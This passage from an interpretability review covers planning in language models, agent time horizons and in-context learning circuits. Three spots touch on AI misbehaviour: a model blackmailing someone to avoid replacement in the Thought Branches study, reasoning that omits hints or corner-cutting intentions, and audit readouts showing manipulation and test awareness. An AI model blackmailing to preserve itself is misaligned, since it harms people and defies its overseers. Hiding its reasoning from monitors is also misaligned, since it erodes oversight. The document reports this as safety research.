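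Their test may be too strict to detect a modest effect. With the first line present and steering on, the model receives the new rhyme directly, so the words leading up to the rhyme can add little, even if they help. When steering was turned off, the models returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time after lines written with steering, compared with nearly 100% after lines written without it. This could mean that the steered lines suited the old rhyme less well. But they had selected couplets that the model already rhymed correctly, which inflates the 100% figure.

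The other test may be too lenient. A first line ending in "night" tends to lead to a second line about darkness, which tends to end in a word like "light" even if the model never planned a rhyme. Comparing the results with chance doesn't rule this out. The steered version is better evidence because the first line belongs to a different rhyme family, and the models still reached the intended family at close to the unsteered rate. But a steering vector made from whole activations may carry the topic of the "-ight" lines along with their sound.

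Another difference, possibly the most important, is what the features represent. The Qwen-3 features that Hanna and Ameisen steered stand for a bare vowel or a final consonant, while those in Claude 3.5 Haiku stand for a word. It is easier to write a line that leads to "rabbit" than one that leads to the sound "-it". In a minority of Qwen-3 14B's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with these features on ordinary story text sometimes made a model produce the whole phrase, more often in the larger models. Backward planning may therefore depend on whether a model has already selected a word, and small models mostly seem to represent a sound instead.

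### The line break again

In Haiku, the planned rhyme was represented at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether this holds more generally, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first token the model generated. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal is specific to the couplets.

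They then took the activation at the line break from a run whose first line had a different rhyme, patched it into the original run, and counted how often the second line ended in the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in up to 63% of samples. In every other model, the patch had almost no effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme could be read from the activation at the line break, but their rhymes changed when the rhyme word at the end of the first line was patched instead. The line-break signal is grade 1 evidence in those two models, and the patching result is a reason not to raise its grade.

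In a short test on stories, Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses. In Llama-3 8B, a probe predicted fairly well which animal the model would introduce in its next sentence. But when they replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another story, fewer than 10% of continuations switched to that story's animal, in every model they tried.

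In Gemma-3-27B, the plan moves from the rhyme word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the rhyme word changes the outcome up to about layer 30, after which patching the line break does. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head had no measurable effect and patching three together had almost none, but patching all five shifted the rhyme in 46% of samples. When they isolated the path from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break, the figure rose to 57%, or 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation.

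That is a grade 3 result with a stated share, which the Claude graphs lack, but it rests on five pairs of prompts. It also covers only forward planning, because the score counts only the final rhyme.

The next stage, from the stored plan to the words of the second line, is clearest in Gemma2 9B. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads there that read the rhyme from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. After a first line ending in "brick", the unsteered model favours "every trick" over "sun and rain" by 2.60 logits. Steering towards "-ain" turns this into a lead of 5.48 for "sun and rain". Without steering, but with the two heads' outputs copied from the steered run, the lead is 4.61. The share recovered is

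$$\frac{4.61+2.60}{5.48+2.60}\approx 0.89$$

and in the other three couplets they analysed it was between 59% and 93%. The two heads attend to the same two tokens throughout the second line, but they make a real difference only at certain points, usually near the end. Later MLP blocks then turn what they bring into specific words.

Gemma3 27B uses the line break to plan its rhymes but does not depend on it alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the rhyme word, the model still planned its rhymes fairly well. It failed only when they blocked both.

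### Where the candidates come from

None of this explains how a model comes up with its candidate rhymes. In the carrot couplet, features for a rhyme sound activate "rabbit" and "habit", but many other English words end in that sound. The full graph offers a clue, because it includes features that promote words containing "ab" to match the "ab" in "grab". These features narrow the options, but they don't explain how the network searches them.

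Researchers also don't know how the model settles on one candidate. The carrot in the first line presumably favours "rabbit", and suppressing "rabbit" brings out "habit", so both are available at the line break. The Haiku account includes no step at which the model compares them. Each candidate may add to the score of its own word, with the model writing the word with the higher total, or one may suppress the other earlier on. These two mechanisms would predict different behaviour in a couplet with two equally good candidates, and testing this seems feasible.

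The failures are just as unexplained. In Haiku, three in ten injected words did not end the line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, about six in ten attempts to change the rhyme failed, though some of those failures reflect models that rhyme poorly anyway. For recall, the strength of a concept in the lens predicts which swaps will fail, but the rhyme experiments have produced no such predictor.

A general algorithm for rhyming, which would be grade 4, seems further off than one for recall. Hanna and Ameisen note that the recall circuit in a small Gemma model resembles the one in Claude. The rhyming mechanism differs more between models. Haiku represents candidate words at the line break, Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information there through a handful of attention heads, and Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B continue to rely on the rhyme word itself. Maar and colleagues found that even within one model,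 planning the answer to a question used different heads from planning a rhyme.

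## Planning over long tasks

A rhyme plan only has to make a line end in a certain word. An AI agent that has to find and fix a fault in a large program must remember the goal, split it into steps, keep track of which steps are done, and revise the plan when a step fails. Long-horizon planning means doing all of this over hundreds or thousands of actions. The agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes some text, ordinary software runs any command in that text and appends the result, and the model continues from there.

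Frontier models can now finish some tasks that take a skilled person days. As of December 2026 there seems to be no published account of the internal computation that lets them do it.

### How long a task models can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it, and runs each model on it six times. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of the human time $T$, the curve can be written as

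$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(T/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off on longer tasks. If $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as $H$. This is roughly the case for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

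The "at least" is there because METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and few were left. The same problem already affected the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Measured human times were also scarce for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

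METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, with the time horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This report is second-hand, so its figures are best treated as approximate. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. They had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

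A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how many hours it takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

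Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's own research tasks that agents finished alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam converts such figures into an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He puts the benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times higher. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, and METR's human times come from people new to the project, who may need up to ten times as long as an insider. It isn't clear that these differences explain the whole gap.

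None of these figures shows that a model plans. An agent could finish a long task by rereading the instructions, looking at the latest error message and doing whatever seems sensible next. The larger Qwen-3 models rhyme in a similar way, looking back for the rhyme sound only near the end of the line. OpenAI's breakdown also suggests that a long task doesn't always need much planning. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, which can take a long time without much of a plan, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. Time horizons are grade 0 evidence, and they are stronger evidence that models finish long tasks than that they plan them.

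### Why the rhyme result does not scale up

The "rabbit" plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku was convenient to study because it concerned a single word. The researchers could find that word in the output and trace the graph backwards from it. A plan to fix a program might lead to a search through some files, a failed test and a change of approach, so there is no single token to trace back from.

An attribution graph explains a single forward pass. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens runs 50,000 of them, and no standard method joins their graphs into one explanation. The graphs also take attention patterns as given. This leaves a gap in explaining how a model writes a couplet, but it may leave out most of the explanation for an agent with a long transcript, where much of what needs explaining is why the model consulted one earlier note and not another.

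Hanna and Ameisen suggest a partial workaround for the missing target word. A graph can start from any direction in activation space, so researchers could find a direction that represents a high-level action, such as refusing or making a particular suggestion, and trace back from it. They add that hardly anyone has done this. The method would help explain a single decision, but not how that decision relates to earlier ones.

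They also doubt that there is a single planning mechanism. The circuits they found differ between tasks, which they attribute to how models are trained. During pretraining, a model predicts the next word of an existing text and then receives the correct word, whatever it predicted. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", its next input is still "an". A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan. Nobody has tested this properly. If this is right, weak planning in the Qwen-3 models is little evidence about frontier agents, which get a lot of reinforcement learning.

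*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of how much a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text it normally writes before answering. Astra's 50% horizon without one is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because Astra scored close to the maximum on the tasks. A 40-hour working week is 60 to 160 times as long. This ratio is crude because the two figures come from different tasks and tools account for some of the difference, but it still suggests that most of a frontier agent's long-task ability depends on text.

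However, models' time horizons without written reasoning are growing faster than expected. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

### What an explanation would have to contain

Write $x_{1:t}$ for everything in the transcript up to token $t$, including tool results, and $a_t$ for the activations that the network computes from it. Then

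$$a_t=f_\theta(x_{1:t}),\qquad x_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid a_t)$$

except where a tool supplies the next token. Here $f_\theta$ is the network with its weights $\theta$, and the second expression means that the system draws the next token from the model's probabilities. The network stores some activations between passes, but this only saves work, because the same transcript would produce the same activations again.

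A standard transformer has no memory independent of its transcript. It can form a plan without writing it down, and later passes can read that plan from stored activations, but those activations are computed from the transcript so far. Many agents also replace an overlong transcript with a summary, after which the model can use only what it can reconstruct from the summary and its files.

A mechanistic account of long-horizon planning therefore has to explain how activations produce a sentence such as "next I'll check the parser", how later forward passes use that sentence, and what affects the agent's actions without being written down. This sets a fairly concrete requirement for each of the four abilities in the definition.

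| Ability | What the mechanism has to identify | An experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a goal | Where the goal is represented when the model acts, long after reading it | Change the goal only there, and see whether later actions serve the new one |
| Splitting it into steps | The computation that turns a goal into a list of steps | Predict the list for a task the researchers haven't seen the model do |
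| Tracking progress | Whether the model relies on its notes or works out progress afresh | Make the notes and the activations disagree, and see which the agent follows |
| Revising after failure | What registers the failure, and what makes the model drop the old step | Suppress the signal, and see whether the agent repeats the failing step |

The tracking experiment is the easiest to start. A researcher could mark an unfinished item as done in an agent's to-do file and see whether the agent skips it. If it does, the file determines what the agent does next. If the agent does the work anyway, it must be checking its progress some other way, and interpretability researchers would have something specific to look for.

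### Which sentences matter

Researchers have made more progress on models' written reasoning. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They mainly tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, taught to reason using outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1, on difficult maths problems.

One experiment measured the importance of a sentence in a chain of thought by cutting the text off just before it and having the model continue a hundred times. Some continuations began with a sentence close in meaning to the original, and others began with a different one. The sentence's importance is how much the final answers differ between these two groups. Deleting the sentence from the finished text would be a poor test, because the sentences after it were written with it in place.

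One problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Multiplying five hexadecimal digits by four bits each gives 20, but that counts the leading zero of the first 6, which is 0110 in binary. The decisive sentence in the model's reasoning was its proposal to convert the number to decimal instead. Across problems, sentences in which the model set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences in which it carried out calculations, which were far more common.

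This is causal evidence about planning, but it comes from intervening on text. It identifies the sentence where the reasoning changed direction without explaining why the network wrote that sentence or how later forward passes used it. The evidence also comes from a small model working on problems that fit on a page or two, with no tools and no external environment where something could go wrong.

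A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025) by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, addressed a further problem: a removed idea often returns a few sentences later. They kept resampling until it stayed away. In one scenario, an open-weight reasoning model working as an agent could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation had unusually little effect on whether the model went through with the blackmail, although a reader of the transcript would probably have picked them out first as the motive.

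### Whether the text reflects the computation

A sentence in a model's written reasoning can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Faithfulness is the extent to which written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested it by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

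Both models are old, and the rates for current ones could be quite different. The test also uses nearly the easiest case for unfaithful reasoning, because a hint is short enough for a model to act on within a few forward passes. A week of debugging takes more computation than the network can do silently, so some of the work has to go through text in some form. This is a decent reason to expect transcripts of long tasks to be more truthful, but it covers only the steps that are too long to do silently. An intention to cut a corner is short, so it may not appear in the transcript.

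Lindsey and colleagues traced a written reasoning step back into Claude 3.5 Haiku's network. They asked the model for five times the cosine of 23423, rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the answer to a step that would lead to it.

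That is backward planning in a chain of thought, traced to a circuit, and it merits grade 3 for the one prompt. The written calculation runs in the opposite direction to the one inside the network, so reading the text isn't enough to tell how the model planned.

### A search for other planning features

If models have features for planned rhymes, they might also have features for planned code. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, looked for these code features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. "Prolepsis" is his term for a pattern in which a transformer commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it.

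He used cross-layer transcoders, the same kind of tool as in the Haiku work. The larger one had 2.5 million features. To see which word each feature promotes, he compared the direction it writes in with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. For code, he searched for the names of data types and for keywords such as "for" and "return", and got 1,883 hits. For cooking, he searched for more than 170 terms and got 628. He rejected all the hits from both searches. The "long" features also promoted the Russian and Portuguese words for "long", so they had nothing to do with the data type, and the "stock" feature was associated with "market".

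Jacopin thinks that rhymes are common enough in web poetry for the model to have separate features for them, but that it has no such features for code or recipes, so this way of locating a plan can't be used there. He doesn't conclude that the model is unable to plan code or recipes. It may plan them by means that don't break down into such features.

The contrast behind this sensible reading is weaker than it looks, because the two searches used different standards. To find rhyme features, he collected features that promote ordinary English words and grouped the words by sound with a pronouncing dictionary. One group contains "we", "he" and "three". Another contains "found", "around" and "ground", and the features that promote "ground" are the same ones he rejected as cooking features because they don't refer to ground beef. By the standard he used for cooking, they aren't rhyme features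 either. Almost any long list of common words would contain rhyming groups.

His causal evidence doesn't establish forward planning as defined in the previous section, which requires a representation that acts more than one token ahead. Adding the "around" feature while suppressing the natural rhyme raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at the last token before the word. Only 9 of the 136 pairs he tried with the smaller transcoder reached a probability of 0.1. In a July 2026 correction, he added that the same intervention at the line break does nothing in these models.

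*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) provides evidence against the null result for code. It found planning circuits in the same model on some short programming problems. The model switched between planning and improvising, even on similar problems. The search started from what the model was about to write in a particular program rather than from a list of keywords, which seems the better method.

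### Networks that play games

Planning is easier to study in a game, where the rules determine whether a plan works. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose current networks are transformers with one token position for each square of the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied one of these networks without the search program that normally runs alongside it, so the network had to choose a move in a single forward pass.

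The puzzles each had one clearly best line of play. Patching activations on the square where the player's *next* move would land disrupted the choice of the present move much more than patching most other squares. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network apparently takes a future move into account when choosing the current one. The patching result is grade 2 evidence, and part of the circuit has been identified: attention heads that carry information from the future square to the present one.

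The most complete account comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck for good by pushing one into a corner. The network is small and recurrent, so it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its state forward. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later push a box. The probes revealed whole routes before the agent moved. The researchers could also make the agent take a different route by writing that route into the activations.

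Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain channels of the network each represent movement in one direction, and a high value at a square means that the plan passes through that square in that direction. Small learned filters extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The strength of a path determines whether the network keeps it over competing paths or backtracks. Training rewarded the network only for solving puzzles, and nobody gave it a search algorithm.

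This account is a strong grade 3 and perhaps the beginning of grade 4. It covers a goal and a way of building and revising steps towards it, which is most of what the definition of long-horizon planning requires. But it depends on features of Sokoban that agents' tasks lack. The plan is laid out on the same grid as the puzzle, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of it, whereas a language model fixing a program has no grid. The Sokoban plan also stays entirely inside the network, while a language model can put part of its plan in a file.

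### What is visible in long transcripts

Current tools mostly show what a frontier agent represents at a given moment. The most direct is the J-lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. This looks like small-scale progress tracking.

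They also applied the lens to alignment audits of Claude models, including Opus 4.6. These audits put a model in situations where it could misbehave. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readouts even when the output didn't mention them. The readouts also showed signs that the model recognised the situation as a test, which the section on situational awareness discusses.

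These words help an auditor decide which part of a transcript to read closely, but they don't amount to a plan. "Leverage" could be something the model intends to use, has noticed someone else using, or is about to reject, and the lens doesn't distinguish between these. The "halfway" readout has the same limitation. To show that it tracks progress, someone would have to replace it with "done" early in the count and see whether the model stops.

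Analysing activations token by token can also produce millions of feature readings for a long transcript, because a sparse autoencoder breaks down the activation at every token into a few active features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt by Der, Kamath and Thompson to reduce this number. They averaged the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, over each turn of a conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Each turn then gets one short list of features, however long the turn is.

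Anthropic compared the averaged features with those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge identified the right turn among ten 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. When asked which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting, and a language model's preference is weak evidence of which description is more complete.

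The averaging is a problem for studying planning because a plan is largely a matter of order, and an average keeps no explicit record of order. An agent that writes its tests before its code could end up with much the same features as one that writes its code first.

In one of their examples, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and Qwen answered 95. The most active averaged feature was one for incorrect answers to number puzzles, so the activations seem to have contained information about the mistake, but Qwen still gave the wrong answer. Revising a plan after a failure would require some later computation to use that information, and a list of active features can't show whether this happens.

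## Learning a new task from a few examples

In-context learning is any improvement at a task that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, an agent that has spent hours debugging a program can learn from its transcript which test fails and what the last fix broke, though neither fact was in its training text. The term covers at least three different abilities, and most research on it uses prompts of a few lines.

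| Ability | Prompt | Continuation | What the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a pattern | lamp moss brick seven lamp moss brick | seven | The sequence |
| Recognising a task | France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru → | Lima | Which familiar task to do |
| Learning a task | dax fep → fep fep dax, wug zib → zib zib wug, blick toma → | toma toma blick | The rule |

Lima appears nowhere in the second prompt. The model must have learned that fact in training, and the examples only indicate which fact about Peru to give. In the third prompt the words are meaningless, and the rule (the second word twice, then the first) presumably appears in no training text. Recognising a task and learning one are not sharply distinct, though, because swapping and doubling are familiar operations, and a model with fixed weights has to apply even a new rule using mechanisms it acquired in training.

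### The induction head

The induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, is probably the best-understood mechanism in any language model. Take the tokens A B C A B, where the next token should be C. Two attention heads in different layers produce it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The stream at C now contains "C" and, in separate directions, "preceded by B".
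2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B forms a query that matches "preceded by B". Only the key at C fits.
3. Most of the head's attention therefore goes to C. The head copies the value there, which encodes the token's identity, and this raises the logit for C.

If the matching key scores 4 and the other four positions score 0, C receives $e^4/(e^4+4)\approx 0.93$ of the attention. A single layer can't do this, because C's position holds no information about the preceding B until the previous-token head has run.

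Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer made only of two attention layers and could read these steps directly from its weights. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training a simplified version changes its weights in only 19 independent ways. Only three of the 19 grew large, one for each step above. When they let only those three change, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner. This result is grade 4, but only for a tiny network on one task.

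### From small models to larger ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads explain in-context learning more broadly. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating induction heads reduced this improvement, while ablating most other heads seemed to increase it. Ablation isolates a head's effect fairly well in such models because, with attention patterns held fixed, the output is close to a sum of each head's contribution.

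Removing a single attention head is a less reliable test in models with MLP blocks, because these blocks can combine the outputs of several heads and hide the loss of one. For large models, the evidence was correlational. Induction heads form during a short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. The conclusion that these heads drive most in-context learning in large models was an inference from this correlation and from the results in small models.

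Later ablations on ordinary language models support part of this account. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models sequences that simple copying can't predict. The sequences consisted of chunks containing the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". Here c is followed by a in the first chunk and by b in the second, so a head that attends to everything that followed c doesn't help predict the next token. The models learned to predict these sequences anyway. Ablating all induction heads reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B models to chance and made the 3B model much worse, whereas ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

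Some induction heads in later layers adjusted to the context and attended mainly to the successor from the right kind of chunk. They seem to depend on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads, which carry forward information about preceding tokens. When the researchers ablated one of these heads in the 1.5B model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed c, but it almost completely stopped favouring the right ones. The same model has to do something similar with ordinary text, such as when it chooses between "Antonio" and "Francisco" after "San".

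Saanum and colleagues call this a complete mechanistic account, which seems too strong. The ablations show that the heads are necessary but not that they are sufficient, and the probes that identified the context-matching heads can't establish what later heads read from those heads. The account gets a modest grade 3 for copying in small Qwen2.5 models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a frontier model.

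If heads adjust as a text goes on, representations might too. In a note Anthropic published in September 2025, Jermyn and Gurnee revisited a comparison from the Claude 3.5 Haiku work, of the features active on English text and its French translation. They found more overlap between the last sentences of paired paragraphs than between the first. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first, so the increase doesn't come from features that respond to a late position. They take this as evidence that the model has a richer understanding later in the context. The result is preliminary, and it concerns what a model represents about a text without giving a mechanism for learning a task from one.

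### Function vectors

An induction head can't answer "Lima", since there is no earlier "Lima" to copy. The leading account of tasks like this uses function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. A function vector is an activation vector that makes a model perform a given task when added to the model's activations on another prompt.

Extracting one for antonyms starts with prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". Researchers save the output of every attention head at the last token and average it over many such prompts. Then they patch the average $\bar a$ for one head at a time into corrupted prompts, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", where the pairs have no common relation, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ ("dirty") rises:

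$$\text{effect}(a)=P(y\mid \tilde p,\; a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the corrupted prompt. Only a few heads have much effect. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model give antonyms with no examples in the prompt. The function vector acts as an operation, whereas J-lens vectors seem to act as arguments to many operations (see the section on reporting internal states).

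Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that contribute to function vectors with induction heads. The two groups overlap little, and the function-vector heads sit slightly deeper in the network. They ablated each group and concluded that function-vector heads matter more for learning from a few examples, especially in larger models. These larger models had about 7 billion parameters, so the trend may or may not hold for frontier models.

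Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier work probably comes from differences in what each team measured. Copying names and phrases that have already appeared helps a model predict late tokens in a long text, whereas few-shot tests mostly depend on recognising a familiar task. Induction heads were clearly crucial for the hierarchical sequences, which involve only repetition. The two kinds of head are also less distinct than the ablations suggest, because function-vector heads score fairly high on tests for induction, and some of them were induction heads earlier in training.

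### The same task in another format

If a function vector represents "antonym", it should be much the same whether the prompts are open questions in English, open questions in French or multiple-choice questions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this on seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and translation, in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts. In the 70B Llama model, the vectors grouped by format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a group.

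The team also looked for heads that represent a relation consistently. They scored each head by whether its outputs were more alike for two prompts with the same relation than for two with different relations, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. In the 70B model, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors did not overlap.

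The researchers then steered the 70B model on prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French. For "salty", the unsteered model favoured the French word. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
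| Open questions in French | "su", apparently the start of French *sucré*, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Multiple-choice answers begin with the bracket, so the vector had carried the layout of its source prompts along with the relation, and is better described as "antonym in a multiple-choice question" than as "antonym". Concept vectors come closer to representing the relation itself, but they had little effect on prompts without examples and seem only to strengthen a task the prompt already contains.

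So the vector that makes a model perform a task probably isn't the model's representation of that task. The causal results still hold. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they identified the same function-vector heads, which suggests that the heads stay the same while the vector they write depends on the format. Task recognition gets grade 2 in these open models of up to 72 billion parameters. We still lack an account of how the examples lead those heads to write one vector and not another, and of how later layers turn "capital of" and "Peru" into "Lima".

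### A lookup table built from the prompt

Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one can depend on different circuits, at least in small networks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Some networks memorised the training chains, while others could handle new ones. The two abilities relied on distinct subcircuits, and which one developed depended on the number of training chains.

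*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how a pretrained language model learns a new task from a few examples. The prompts pair short sentences with invented labels. "The train was two hours late" might get the label "bar" and "We danced until morning" the label "foo". After up to twelve such lines, the model has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao worked mainly on Qwen3-4B-Base and repeated much of the analysis on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

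In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) to the label that follows it. The label's position then holds both the class and the label's identity. At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then find the stored classes that match it and copy their labels. The readers are essentially induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

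Two experiments separate the roles of attention keys and values in this memory. Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt affected the answer mostly through the values at the label positions. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class affected it mostly through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer.

Reading also depends on labels being repeated. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. Heads in early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no label in particular. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch to find out why this gating exists. It appeared only when the training data made copying an unrepeated label likely to be wrong.

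They also derived a formula for how much attention $m$ a reader pays to the matching labels:

$$m=\frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L}+(N-n)+r}$$

The prompt contains $N$ labels, of which $n$ match. $L$ is how strongly the head favours a match, and $r$ covers everything else it might attend to. Constants fitted on prompts with twelve examples predicted the attention on prompts with one example per class reasonably well, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen. On prompts with eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15, and the formula overestimated almost every head. One head gave the matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine, so extra examples mostly split the same total attention among more labels.

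This is a solid grade 3 for labelling short sentences. Patching twenty readers reproduced about 60% of the effect of changing an example's class. With only 189 of its 1,152 attention heads active at the final position, the model did the task better than the intact model, because many of the removed heads work against the answer. The circuit is therefore sufficient for the task but doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and the failure on longer prompts keeps it below grade 4.

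### What the circuit cannot learn

More examples never help these models learn some rules, such as sorting words by their third letter or by whether they have an odd or even number of letters. The models have no linear representation of these properties at the end of the prompt, so the circuit has no class to store. When Gao and Gao wrote a class signal into the label positions by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The circuit can attach new labels only to distinctions the model already makes. Whether that counts as learning a task is partly a matter of definition, but it is less than the nonsense-word prompt requires.

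*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can represent the role of each part of a prompt without this reliably constraining its output. The contributions to the output also have to be large enough, and enough of them have to push in the same direction.

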